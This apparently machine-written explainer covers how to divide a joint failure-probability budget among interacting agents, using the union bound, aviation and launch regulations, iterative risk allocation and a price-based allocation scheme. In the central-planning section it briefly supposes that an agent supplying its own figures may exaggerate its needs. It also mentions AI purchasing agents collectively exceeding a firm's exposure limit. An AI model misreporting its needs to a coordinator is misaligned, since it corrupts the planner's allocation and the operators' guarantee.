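# How to divide a joint safety risk budget among many interacting AI agents

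## What is a joint risk budget, and why divide it?

A joint risk budget is an upper limit on the probability that anything goes wrong in a team of agents, such as aircraft, robots or software, during a given task or period. The idea grew out of control engineering. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2009) gives an example in which two unmanned aircraft fight a forest fire. One is a water tanker, and the other watches the fire with its sensors. Losing either one fails the mission, and the operator will accept at most a 0.1% chance of that. Both aircraft work better close to the ground but are also more likely to crash there. The problem is to decide how low each one may fly within that limit.

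The 0.1% budget covers the pair, so neither aircraft can settle this alone, and someone has to divide the budget between them. Dividing a budget $\Delta$ among $N$ agents means choosing a risk share $\delta_i$ for each agent $i$, which is the part of the budget that agent may use.

If every agent has its own sensible limit but the team has none, the team can still take on too much risk, because a fixed allowance per agent, multiplied by enough agents, exceeds any fixed total. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated fifty AI purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000, at a limited rate, for a firm willing to bear $250,000 of exposure in all. When a price alert made buying attractive to all of them at once, every order stayed within its agent's cap, but the firm's exposure averaged 2.4 times its limit. With ten agents the same caps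 were safe, and with a thousand the exposure reached 48 times the limit. This budget counts money, not probability of failure, and the exact multiples depend on the simulation's settings.

### From one limit to many

Let $F_i$ be the event that agent $i$ fails at some point during the task. The requirement on the team, known as a joint chance constraint, is

$$\Pr[F_1 \cup F_2 \cup \dots \cup F_N] \le \Delta .$$

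In this form it is awkward to use. Checking it takes the joint distribution of everything that might go wrong for every agent. Even for a single vehicle with well-behaved random disturbances, as Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, note, the integral has no closed form. The standard way round is Boole's inequality, also called the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The proof takes two lines. Let $X$ be the number of agents that fail, and let $\mathbf{1}[X \ge 1]$ equal 1 if any agent fails and 0 otherwise. Then

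$$\mathbf{1}[X \ge 1] \le X \quad \text{in every possible outcome, so, averaging both sides,}$$

$$\Pr[F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_N] = \Pr[X \ge 1] \le \mathbb{E}[X] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Pr[F_i] .$$

The last step holds because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the events are dependent. The rest of the proof doesn't assume independence either.

Now suppose each agent keeps its own probability of failure at or below $\delta_i$, and the shares sum to no more than $\Delta$. Then

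$$\Pr[F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_N] \le \sum_i \Pr[F_i] \le \sum_i \delta_i \le \Delta ,$$

and the team meets its constraint. This is most of the reason for dividing the budget at all. Each agent faces a condition that mentions only its own failures, which it can (in principle) check by itself, and the only thing the agents have to coordinate is the sum. Control engineers call the step risk allocation. They still rely on it: *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) uses the same inequality to split one joint constraint into many individual ones.

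A team can stay within $\Delta$ even when one agent exceeds its share, so dividing the budget rules out some plans that the operator would have accepted.

### What the bound wastes

Take ten agents, a budget of 1%, and equal shares of 0.1%. What the division costs depends on how the failures fall together.

| How the ten agents fail | Probability of any failure, at 0.1% each | Largest equal share that would still be safe |
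|---|---|---|
| Never two in the same run | 1% | 0.1% |
| Independently | 0.9955% | 0.1005% |
| Always all together | 0.1% | 1% |

Knowing that the failures are independent helps surprisingly little. The exact share solves $1-(1-\delta)^{10} = 0.01$, which gives 0.1005%, so an operator who was certain of independence could raise each share by only about half of one percent of its size. The larger shares would also break the guarantee if the failures in fact never coincided, because ten shares of 0.1005% add up to slightly more than the budget.

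The waste comes from the gap between $\mathbb{E}[X]$ and $\Pr[X \ge 1]$, which is the expected number of failures beyond the first. When failures are rare and independent, a second one in the same run is very rare, and Ono and colleagues estimate that the gap is then of order $\Delta^2$. The bound is therefore close only when $\Delta$ is small. With a budget of 50% divided into ten shares of 5%, independent agents would produce a failure only about 40% of the time.

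At the other extreme, where one failure always means all of them, equal shares waste a fraction $(N-1)/N$ of the budget, or nine tenths of it for ten agents. Ono and colleagues expect most practical problems to lie nearer the extreme where little is wasted, because a vehicle that hits one obstacle does not usually hit another. That is reasonable for obstacles but much less obviously right for a team whose members share parts. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) paired two copies of one language model, and both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one did. With failures that overlap this much, the union bound would leave nearly half the budget unused.

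Equal shares are the simplest choice, but any non-negative shares that sum to $\Delta$ give the same guarantee. A planner can do better by giving a larger share to the agent that gains more from taking risk.

### What a budget has to name

A risk budget must specify an event, a period and a set of agents as well as a limit such as "at most 1%", because changing any of them changes how much risk the same figure allows.

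The event that a risk budget limits should depend on the team. In the longer report behind their paper, *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (2009), Ono and Williams count the loss of any one agent as failure of the whole system, and compare it to a crewed mission, where losing one crew member is a failure whatever else goes well. That seems right for the firefighting pair, but a budget built on it would be far too strict for a swarm of a hundred cheap drones that can lose five and still finish. A team may also need separate budgets for different events. In the later planning paper by Ono and colleagues, a passenger in a small automated aircraft accepts a 1% chance of missing the goals of the flight, such as reaching a scenic area on time, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

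The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial rocket launches and limits the casualties that each may be expected to cause. Until 2016 it applied a separate limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches to each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast). The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a combined limit of 100 per million. A launch with 50 per million from debris and 10 from the other two hazards would have failed the old rule but passes the new one. Unlike the three fixed limits, the pooled budget lets an operator distribute the allowed risk among the hazards where it is most useful.

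The period a budget covers matters just as much. In the current regulation, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, the launch limit for an orbital flight runs from liftoff to orbital insertion, and re-entry has a separate limit of the same size. A suborbital flight has a single limit for the whole trip. SpaceX's Starship test flights came close to orbit without reaching it, so the FAA treated them as suborbital. SpaceX asked the FAA to count the ascent and descent separately, and the FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory* (2024) granted the request, which doubled the permitted total to 200 per million. The FAA argued that the chosen path would drop any debris in the Indian Ocean, while a random re-entry from orbit would carry a risk 40 to 50 times the normal limit. Even so, the total doubled because the flight was split into two phases. Splitting a budget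 by period can also raise the total risk allowed for a team of agents. A budget of 1% a day allows about a 26% chance of at least one failure over thirty independent days.

The sum over agents must include everything that can cause the event. If an agent can start copies of itself during a task, the copies must draw on their parent's share, or the shares will no longer add up to $\Delta$.

### Probability, expected cost and penalties

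The FAA's collective limit is on the expected number of casualties, so it is not a joint chance constraint. Expected values add exactly, so the agency can sum the three hazards without using an inequality or wasting any of the risk budget. However, they do not distinguish frequent small harms from rare large ones. One casualty in every ten thousand launches and a hundred casualties in one launch out of a million both come to 100 expected casualties per million launches. The regulation therefore adds other criteria, including a cap on any one person's probability of becoming a casualty (one in a million per launch, for most of the public) and a separate requirement to guard against high-consequence events.

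The same choice arises for agents that learn by trial and error. Let $C$ be the total safety cost of one run and $d$ the cost budget. A limit on expected cost requires $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$, while a chance constraint requires $\Pr[C > d] \le \delta$. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, warn that limiting expected cost may leave rare runs with very high costs uncontrolled. For example, a policy with zero cost in 99 runs out of 100 and a cost of $100d$ in the other has an expected cost of exactly $d$. It meets the expected-cost limit but violates the chance constraint for any $\delta$ below 1%. However, the chance constraint ignores how far costs exceed $d$. A policy with a cost of $1000d$ in one run out of 200 and zero cost in the rest satisfies a 1% chance constraint, even though its expected cost is $5d$.

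A limit on expected cost can guarantee a bound on the probability of failure, depending on how the cost is defined. Ono and colleagues argue that such limits cannot do this, which is too strong as a general statement. If $C$ is 1 when the team fails and 0 when it does not, then $\mathbb{E}[C]$ is the probability of failure. If $C$ is the number of agents that fail, the union bound shows that keeping $\mathbb{E}[C]$ at or below $\Delta$ is enough to satisfy the joint chance constraint. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for robots, that a suitable cost limit can imply the probability limit but is not equivalent to it. The ten agents that always fail together meet a joint budget of 1% if each has a 1% chance of failing, but their expected number of failures is 0.1, ten times the cost limit of 0.01.

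Researchers often choose expected cost anyway, because it is much easier to compute with. Lu and Yi explain that a problem with expected-cost limits reduces to a linear program when the dynamics are known. A chance constraint depends on the whole course of a run, and the set of policies that satisfy it is hard to search because it is generally not convex. Constrained reinforcement learning mostly uses expected costs for this reason, so when reading its safety results, it helps to check which of the two quantities is limited.

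Ono and Williams distinguish three ways to trade risk against performance: charge a penalty for failure and maximise the total, cap the risk and maximise performance under the cap, or set a floor on performance and minimise risk. They leave the choice to the operator but find the cap particularly useful when failure is rare and severe, as with loss of life. A penalty is weaker than either limit because the risk it produces depends on everything else in the objective. Suppose an agent treats a failure as costing $1 million. It will then accept an extra 0.1% chance of failing for any gain above $1,000. If business improves and such gains become common, the agent will take more risk without anyone having decided that it should.

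Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the general case against fixed penalties in deep learning. A penalty coefficient sets how heavily risk counts against the objective, but not the level of risk that results, so finding a coefficient that meets a given limit usually means training repeatedly. In some problems no coefficient works. Their example is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit between 0 and 1. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is $x = \pi/6$. Minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead gives $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit, whenever $c$ is below 1, and gives 0, which is needlessly cautious, whenever $c$ is above 1. For a team of agents, their point about accountability seems at least as important. Loosening a stated limit is a visible decision, whereas lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning.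 Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, and in convex problems the right coefficient does reproduce the limit, if it can be found.

That last possibility is the basis of one of the three main ways to divide a budget. A coordinator announces a price per unit of failure probability, each agent works out how much risk it would buy, and the coordinator adjusts the price until the purchases add up to $\Delta$. The second way is central planning, in which one planner with a model of every agent sets each agent's share. In the third, agents that learn by reinforcement learning can train under a common limit with no explicit shares, so each agent's share is whatever risk its trained policy turns out to use.

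## How does a central planner set each agent's share?

The simplest way to set shares is a fixed rule that treats every part of a system alike. Aircraft certification works like this. The parts are failure conditions, which are dangerous states of the aircraft such as the loss of all flight controls, and the rule allows each catastrophic one a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, explains where the figure came from, and Sassofia (2024), a training company, repeats the explanation for engineers today. The derivation has three steps:

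1. Serious accidents had been happening about once in every million flight hours.
2. The aircraft's own systems caused about 10% of them. Regulators therefore asked that all the systems of a new design together cause at most one serious accident in ten million hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, $10^{-7}/100 = 10^{-9}$ per hour.

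The first two numbers are rough estimates from the accident record. The third is a guess, and the guidance describes it as arbitrary. If regulators had set only the total, nobody could have known whether a design met it until engineers had analysed every system on the aircraft and added up the results. With a fixed share, brake designers can check their own work without waiting for the autopilot designers.

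The drawback is that nobody controls the total. An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions, each at its limit, would have three times the intended risk. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) keeps the one-in-a-billion figure and accepts results up to three times higher as "on the order of" it, so even 100 conditions could add up to $3 \times 10^{-7}$. The rule can also make the total stricter than anyone intended. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, European regulators plan to apply the same $10^{-9}$ to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. If such an aircraft had only 30 catastrophic conditions, the rule would hold it to a total of $3 \times 10^{-8}$, which is stricter than the target for an airliner.

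Engineers then divide each condition's $10^{-9}$ among the combinations of component failures that could cause it, and these smaller shares need not be equal. The FAA circular gives an example with seven combinations. The most likely has a probability of $10^{-9}$ over a flight of 2.5 hours, and the least likely has a probability of less than two in a trillion. Together, the seven come to about $2.2 \times 10^{-9}$ per flight, or $0.9 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, which is within the limit. The design still does not comply, partly because the most likely combination includes a fault that can stay hidden for 1,000 hours. The chance that this fault is present is 0.4%, and a separate rule limits it to 0.1%. The FAA also rejects, with narrow exceptions, any design in which a single failure is catastrophic, however small its estimated probability. It evidently does not rely on the shares alone, which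 seems wise when the probabilities are too small to measure directly.

A limit per flight hour also does not cap the number of accidents, because the total grows with the hours flown. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours. A failure condition at its limit would have about a 6% chance of ever occurring in that fleet, which fits the FAA's description of such conditions as not expected to occur in the whole life of an aircraft type. A hundred such conditions would cause six accidents on average.

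Satellites raise the same problem more sharply, because one operator may fly thousands of them. In 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites, limited each satellite in low Earth orbit to a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a large object during its time in orbit. A constellation of 10,000 satellites, all at that limit, would have ten collisions on average. The commission left open whether to limit the constellation as a whole. The usual case for a joint budget is stronger here because debris from a collision endangers everyone. But under a limit per constellation, the total risk allowed would depend on how many firms own the satellites. Ten firms with 1,000 satellites each could together run ten times the risk of one firm with 10,000, even if the satellites and orbits were identical. A regulator that limited the total risk in the orbit instead would have to divide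 one budget among all operators and shrink everyone's share whenever a new one arrived.

Equal shares also ignore what each agent would do with its share.

### From a share to a safety margin

To compare what agents gain from risk, a planner needs to know what a share buys. Suppose an aircraft plans to fly at height $h$ above the trees, and its actual height differs from the plan by a Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sigma$. It crashes if the error takes it below zero, which happens with probability $\Phi(-h/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Keeping that probability at or below the share $\delta$ means

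$$h \ge \sigma\, z(\delta), \qquad z(\delta) = \Phi^{-1}(1-\delta).$$

The share is now a safety margin, measured in standard deviations. This makes planning much simpler, because the planner can solve a deterministic problem in which the planned path must stay at least that far from danger.

| Share $\delta$ | Margin $z(\delta)$, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 |
| 1% | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 |
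| 0.01% | 3.72 |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 |

Extra risk helps an agent most when its share is small. Raising a share from 0.01% to 0.02% cuts the margin by 0.18 standard deviations, whereas adding the same amount to a share of 1% cuts it by only 0.004. In general, the slope of the margin $z(\delta)$ with respect to the share $\delta$ is $z'(\delta) = -1/\varphi(z(\delta))$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density.

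The margins in the table assume Gaussian errors and can be much too small if the errors have heavier tails. A planner that knew the standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution would need a margin of 31.6 standard deviations to guarantee a risk of at most 0.1%, about ten times the Gaussian margin.

### Moving risk away from where it is idle

Most plans can go wrong at many moments, and few of those moments need an equal share of the risk budget. Ono and colleagues illustrate this with a racing driver who accepts a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall shortens the route at a corner but not on a straight. A driver who keeps the same margin all the way round therefore uses some of that 0.1% on the straights without shortening the route.

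A planner for a team faces the same problem with a longer list. Ten agents, each with two limits to respect at each of twenty time steps, need 400 shares. Early methods simply made them equal. The standard way to do better dates from 2008, when Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, proposed a procedure for a single vehicle. It extends to a team if the planner puts every agent's constraints on one list:

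1. Give every constraint an equal share of $\Delta$.
2. Convert the shares into margins, and find the best plan that respects them.
3. Sort the constraints into active ones, where the plan presses right up against the margin, and inactive ones, where it has room to spare.
4. For each inactive constraint, calculate the risk $r$ that the plan really runs there, and lower the share from $\delta$ to $\alpha\delta + (1-\alpha)r$, where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1.
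5. Divide the freed risk equally among the active constraints.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the cost no longer falls, or when the constraints are all active or all inactive.

(The published pseudocode has the test for a falling cost the wrong way round, so anyone who copies it literally will get a loop that stops when it should continue.)

For example, suppose two drones have a joint budget of 0.1%, split into shares of 0.05%, so each must stay at least 3.29 standard deviations from danger. The first drone could do its job better by going closer. The second drone's job keeps it 4 standard deviations away anyway, where its risk is only 0.003%. With $\alpha = 0.7$, one round of the procedure lowers the second drone's share to 0.036% and raises the first drone's to 0.064%, which reduces the first drone's margin to 3.22. After another round, the shares are 0.026% and 0.074%. With more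 rounds, the second drone's share approaches the 0.003% that it uses, and the first drone's margin approaches 3.10.

No round can make the plan worse. Step 4 only removes room that the current plan was not using, so that plan is still allowed. Step 5 relaxes some margins, which can only add options. The shares never add up to more than $\Delta$, so the planner can stop after any round and still have a safe plan.

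Ono and Williams tested the procedure on 237 random problems, with a budget of 5% over ten time steps. It took a third of a second on average and reached an average objective value of 0.0906, where lower is better. Particle control, which plans against a large sample of simulated disturbances and does not use the union bound, took 212 seconds and reached 0.0959. A faster method with a much cruder bound took 0.05 seconds, but its objective value was nearly four times as high. When Ono and Williams simulated the plans from their own procedure, 3.8% failed, so about a quarter of the budget was unused. They did not test fixed equal shares, so the results don't show how much of the improvement over the fastest method comes from reallocating risk and how much from the union bound being less crude.

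A planner can also avoid wasting some of the risk budget before it solves anything. A vehicle misses a square obstacle if it is beyond just one of the four sides. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2021) proves that the planner loses nothing by giving a share only to that side. With a budget of 1% split equally across two square obstacles and ten time steps, this raises each share from 0.0125% to 0.05% and reduces the margin from 3.66 to 3.29 standard deviations.

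The iterative procedure requires that a plan exist under the starting shares. Suppose one drone has to pass through a gap where its risk is at least 0.07%, while the other needs almost none. The pair can meet a budget of 0.1%, but with 0.05% each the first drone has no acceptable plan, so the procedure has nothing to improve. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (Dai, Schaffert and colleagues, 2018) deals with this problem in robot arms. Its planner starts from a plan that may break its limits, then moves risk from constraints with room to spare to those whose estimated risk exceeds their share. It also pushes the path away from obstacles at those points, and then tries again. This isn't guaranteed to produce a safe plan, and the planner stops after a set number of attempts.

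### When both agents want more

Moving idle risk is easy to justify because nobody loses by it. The harder decision comes when every agent could use more. Consider a simplified version of the firefighting pair, in which both aircraft want to fly as low as possible but a lower path is worth 100 times as much for the water tanker (aircraft 1) as for the observer (aircraft 2). With a joint budget of 0.1%, and heights measured in standard deviations, the planner must choose shares to

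$$\text{minimise } 100\,z(\delta_1) + z(\delta_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta_1 + \delta_2 = 0.001 .$$

Iterative Risk Allocation leaves the equal shares unchanged here. Both aircraft fly right at their margins, so both constraints are active and there is no unused risk to move. The procedure stops immediately, with a cost of 332.3. Ono and Williams acknowledge that having every constraint active does not prove that a plan is the best one. This limitation matters more for teams than for the single vehicle they had in mind, because several agents may well compete for risk in this way.

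What the planner needs to compare is the gain from a little more risk. At equal shares, an extra 0.001 percentage points would lower the tanker's cost by about 0.56, while taking the same amount from the observer would raise its cost by about 0.006. The trade is clearly worth making, and so is the next one. But each transfer makes risk a little less valuable to the tanker and more valuable to the observer, and the planner should stop when the two gains are equal:

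$$\frac{100}{\varphi(z(\delta_1))} = \frac{1}{\varphi(z(\delta_2))} .$$

Because $\varphi(z)$ is proportional to $e^{-z^2/2}$, this simplifies to $z(\delta_2)^2 - z(\delta_1)^2 = 2\ln 100 \approx 9.21$. Solving this equation together with the budget constraint gives the tanker about 99.3% of the risk and lowers the cost to 313.6.

| Tanker's part of the budget | Tanker's height | Observer's height | Total cost |
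|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.72 | 3.12 | 375.0 |
| 50% | 3.29 | 3.29 | 332.3 |
| 90% | 3.12 | 3.72 | 315.9 |
| 99.3% | 3.09 | 4.33 | 313.6 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 4.75 | 313.8 |

The best split is very uneven, but the cost changes little near it. A planner that guessed 90% for the tanker would get nearly nine tenths of the available saving. That saving is modest, at under 6% of the cost, even though the weight on flying low is 100 times as large for one aircraft as for the other. If the ratio were 2 to 1, the best split would be about 68% to 32%, and it would beat equal shares by only half of one percent. Equal shares may therefore be good enough for a team of similar agents. Getting the order of the agents wrong does more harm. Giving the tanker only 10% of the budget makes the cost 13% higher than with equal shares.

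The general condition has the same form. Let $J_i(\delta_i)$ be the lowest cost that agent $i$ can achieve with a share of $\delta_i$. At the best division, every agent with a positive share has the same marginal gain,

$$-\frac{dJ_1}{d\delta_1} = -\frac{dJ_2}{d\delta_2} = \dots = -\frac{dJ_N}{d\delta_N} ,$$

because otherwise the planner could lower the total by moving a little risk from an agent with a small gain to one with a larger gain. If each cost is a weight $w_i$ times a Gaussian margin $\sigma_i z(\delta_i)$, the best shares are roughly proportional to $w_i\sigma_i$. An agent should therefore get more risk if it values proximity more, and also if its position is less certain, since the same cut in risk costs it more distance.

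In a fuller simulation, Ono and Williams gave the pair the same 100-to-1 weights and the same 0.1% budget, and modelled ten time steps, with the tanker above the fire at steps 6 and 7. The tanker received 99.2% of the risk, almost exactly as in the simplified version. It used 99.9% of its share above the fire, and flew as high as it could before and after. Their solver chose the shares and the flight path together, so it didn't need the iterative procedure, which would have got stuck.

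Equal marginal gains are guaranteed to identify the best division only if the problem is convex, which means roughly that there are no separate valleys in which a search could settle on a poor answer. For the standard problem, Ono and Williams prove convexity under these conditions:

- the agents' motion is linear in their state and their controls;
- the disturbances are Gaussian, with a known spread that does not depend on the plan;
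- the cost is a convex function of the plan;
- the safe region is convex, as a corridor is and a field with a tree in it is not;
- the budget $\Delta$ is at most 50%.

The last condition comes from the margin. Its second derivative is $z/\varphi(z)^2$, which is positive only while $z$ is, and $z$ turns negative once $\delta$ exceeds one half. Hardly any operator would accept such a budget, so this condition holds in practice. The others can easily fail. *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) deals with a planner that controls the spread of a vehicle's position as well as its average path. The margin is then the product of the spread and a function of the share, both of which the planner chooses, so the problem may no longer be convex. Earlier work had fixed the shares in advance, which kept the rest solvable by standard methods. The 2020 paper returns to two alternating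 stages, one that plans with fixed shares and one that adjusts them.

### What happens to unspent risk

A team of agents rarely carries out its first plan unchanged. When new wind data comes in or an agent finishes early, the planner divides the risk budget again, which requires knowing how much of it is left.

A team that gets halfway without an accident has still used the risk it was allowed for the first half. Suppose the tanker plans two passes over the fire with a 0.05% risk on each. After a safe first pass, the planner cannot put that 0.05% back into the budget, because the aircraft ran the risk whether or not it crashed. If the planner did so after every pass and allowed the full 0.1% each time, thirty passes would bring the total to about 3%. The second pass can carry slightly more risk than the first (0.050025%), since it only happens if the first one succeeds, but the difference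 is negligible.

Iterative Risk Allocation was designed for model predictive control, in which a controller plans some way ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans again from the new position. The joint constraint in Ono and Williams covers one planning horizon. If the controller starts each new plan with a fresh risk budget $\Delta$, the mission as a whole may exceed the limit even though every plan respects it.

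The planner can, however, freely move risk that the team has planned for but not yet taken. If rain puts out the fire after the first pass, the planner can give the second pass's 0.05% to any other aircraft still at work. It can also reassign the unused risk of an aircraft that has landed early, as long as it knows that the aircraft will not take off again.

A running account keeps these cases straight. Just before each step $t$, the planner calculates $r_t$, the probability that any agent fails during that step given everything known by then, and subtracts it from the balance. A safe outcome earns no refund. If the planner never lets the balance fall below zero, however events turn out, then

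$$\Pr[\text{any failure}] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \le \Delta .$$

This is the union bound again, applied to time steps, and it holds even when later plans depend on earlier events. So the planner can reallocate the remaining risk budget among agents at every step without weakening the guarantee.

Bad luck can leave the planner with no plan that fits the remaining budget. Suppose 0.05% remains when a gust pushes the tanker low, and even the safest way out carries a 2% risk. The original plan may still have been sound, because its 0.1% risk was an average over all the gusts that might have come, including mild ones. But the planner now needs a fallback, such as taking the least dangerous route and cancelling everything optional. If an aircraft is lost, the event the budget was meant to prevent has already happened, so the operator has to set a new budget for the remaining aircraft.

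### What central planning costs

The more visible drawback of a central planner is its computation time. Ono and Williams timed one on random problems for teams of different sizes. It took 13.9 seconds for two agents, 63.8 for four and 318.5 for eight, so each doubling of the team multiplied the time by about five. At that rate, 64 agents would take about eleven hours. They used an ordinary 2009 computer. A newer one would be much faster, but the time would still grow at the same rate with team size, so a team that has to replan every few seconds would soon become too large for a central planner.

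Those problems were convex. Obstacles make the problem nonconvex and considerably harder, because the planner has to choose which side of each obstacle to pass on. One vehicle that must avoid a square obstacle over ten time steps has $4^{10}$, or about a million, combinations of sides, and two vehicles have about a trillion. Ono and colleagues search these combinations by branch and bound. The planner calculates a bound on how good any plan in a group of combinations could be, and discards the group if that bound is worse than the best plan found so far. This removes most of the work in many cases, but the number of combinations still grows just as fast. Dai and colleagues object that the method still becomes exponentially slower in complicated three-dimensional spaces or with several agents. Agents that have to avoid each other add more choices of this kind, because each pair needs a decision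 about who passes on which side.

The planner also has to know how each agent moves, how large its errors are, what limits it must respect and how much it gains from taking risk. If the planner is wrong about the gains, it divides the risk badly and the team performs worse than it could, but the shares still sum to $\Delta$ and the guarantee holds. This assumes an honest mistake, and an agent that supplies its own figures may have reason to exaggerate its needs. If the planner is wrong about the size of an agent's errors, the margins are wrong and the guarantee fails.

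Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour show how easily the second kind of mistake arises. If a planner estimates the average position of an obstacle from samples and sets the margin as if the estimate were exact, there is a 50% chance that the true risk exceeds the limit, because the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Collecting more samples doesn't change this chance, but it makes the excess smaller. With 100 samples, the estimate is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation, which would turn a risk of 0.10% into about 0.14%. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour therefore widen the margin by an amount that depends on the number of samples, so that the limit holds with high confidence. In a team, the planner would need such a correction for every agent, and poorly measured agents would need wider margins.

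The central planner would not need much of this knowledge if each agent could work out its own marginal gain from taking more risk. At the best division, these gains are all equal, and a coordinator would have to announce their common value as the price of risk.

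## Can agents settle their shares through a price on risk?

The coordinator can find that common value by trying different prices and adding up how much risk the agents ask for at each one. Ono and Williams built a planner, Market-based Iterative Risk Allocation (MIRA), that works this way. Each agent plans for itself at the announced price, so the coordinator needs no model of how an agent moves or what it gains from risk. The payment for risk is a term that each agent adds to its own cost when it plans, and no money changes hands.

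### Why separate choices give the planner's answer

As before, let $J_i(\delta_i)$ be the lowest cost that agent $i$ can achieve with a share of $\delta_i$. The central problem is to minimise $\sum_i J_i(\delta_i)$ while keeping $\sum_i \delta_i \le \Delta$. Let $p$ be the Lagrange multiplier on the budget, which is the weight that the optimisation puts on that constraint. Ono and Williams start from the standard conditions for the best division:

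$$J_i'(\delta_i) + p = 0 \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_i \delta_i \le \Delta, \qquad p \ge 0, \qquad p\Big(\sum_i \delta_i - \Delta\Big) = 0 .$$

The equation $J_i'(\delta_i) + p = 0$ involves one agent at a time. It is also the condition for agent $i$, working alone, to minimise

$$J_i(\delta_i) + p\,\delta_i ,$$

which is its own cost plus a charge of $p$ per unit of failure probability. So the multiplier acts as a price, and at the right price the agents jointly solve the central problem without any of them seeing it. The last condition covers the case where risk is plentiful. If the agents would use less than $\Delta$ even for free, the right price is zero.

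A short argument confirms that nothing is lost. Suppose that at some price $p$ the agents choose shares $\delta_i^*$ that add up to exactly $\Delta$, and compare them with any other shares $\delta_i$ within the budget. Each agent preferred $\delta_i^*$ at that price, so $J_i(\delta_i^*) + p\,\delta_i^* \le J_i(\delta_i) + p\,\delta_i$. Adding this up over the agents gives

$$\sum_i J_i(\delta_i^*) \le \sum_i J_i(\delta_i) + p\Big(\sum_i \delta_i - \Delta\Big) \le \sum_i J_i(\delta_i) ,$$

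because the bracket is never positive. This holds for cost functions of any shape. Convexity matters for a different reason: without it, there may be no price at which the agents' choices add up to $\Delta$.

### Finding the price

The amount of risk that agent $i$ asks for at price $p$ is its demand, $D_i(p)$. Ono (2012), in his doctoral thesis *Robust, Goal-directed Plan Execution with Bounded Risk*, proves that in the convex problem each agent's demand changes continuously with the price and never rises as the price goes up. The full procedure is then:

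1. Each agent reports how much risk it would take if risk were free, and the least risk with which it can do its job at all.
2. If the free amounts add up to $\Delta$ or less, the price is zero and the agents can go ahead. If the minimum amounts add up to more than $\Delta$, no set of shares will work and the coordinator stops.
3. Otherwise the coordinator announces a price $p$.
4. Each agent minimises $J_i(\delta_i) + p\,\delta_i$ and reports its demand. The same calculation gives the agent its route and divides its share among the moments of its own plan.
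5. If the demands add up to $\Delta$, within a small tolerance, they become the shares. If they add up to more, the coordinator raises the price. If they add up to less, it lowers the price. Then it returns to step 3.

Economists call this kind of repeated adjustment tâtonnement, or a Walrasian auction.

In the simplified firefighting example, aircraft $i$ has the cost $w_i\,z(\delta_i)$, with $w_1 = 100$ for the tanker and $w_2 = 1$ for the observer. At price $p$ it picks the height where $\varphi(z) = w_i/p$, which is

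$$z = \sqrt{2 \ln \frac{p}{w_i\sqrt{2\pi}}}\,, \qquad D_i(p) = 1 - \Phi(z) .$$

| Price | Tanker's demand | Observer's demand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.331% | 0.0023% | 0.334% |
| 20,000 | 0.154% | 0.0011% | 0.155% |
| 29,900 | 0.0993% | 0.0007% | 0.100% |
| 50,000 | 0.0568% | 0.0004% | 0.057% |

With a budget of 0.1%, the price settles at about 29,900 cost units per unit of probability, or 0.30 units per 0.001 percentage points of crash risk. With equal shares, that smaller amount of risk was worth 0.56 to the tanker and 0.006 to the observer. Now it is worth 0.30 to both, so neither would gain from trading. The operator can also use the price to estimate the effect of a tighter budget. Lowering it from 0.1% to 0.09% would add about 3 units to a total cost of 313.6.

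The procedure does not specify how far to move the price in each round. The simplest rule changes it in proportion to the excess demand:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \max\Big\{p + \lambda\Big(\sum_i D_i(p) - \Delta\Big),\ 0\Big\} .$$

This converges if $\lambda$ is small enough, but the threshold is hard to know in advance. In the two-aircraft example, the price never settles if $\lambda$ is above about 55 million. With a $\lambda$ of one million it settles, but near the answer each round closes less than 4% of the remaining gap.

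MIRA instead finds the price by solving $\sum_i D_i(p) - \Delta = 0$ with Brent's method, a standard root-finding algorithm. The coordinator keeps two prices, one too low and one too high, so the right price must lie between them. It guesses the next price by fitting a line or a curve to the demands so far, and uses the midpoint when the guess is poor. This requires demand to be continuous, but it doesn't require the slope of the demand curve, which would be hard for agents to calculate. Ono and Williams knew of no earlier use of such methods in tâtonnement. They suggest that economists had ignored them because no real market adjusts its prices this way, which doesn't matter when the goal is only to find the right price.

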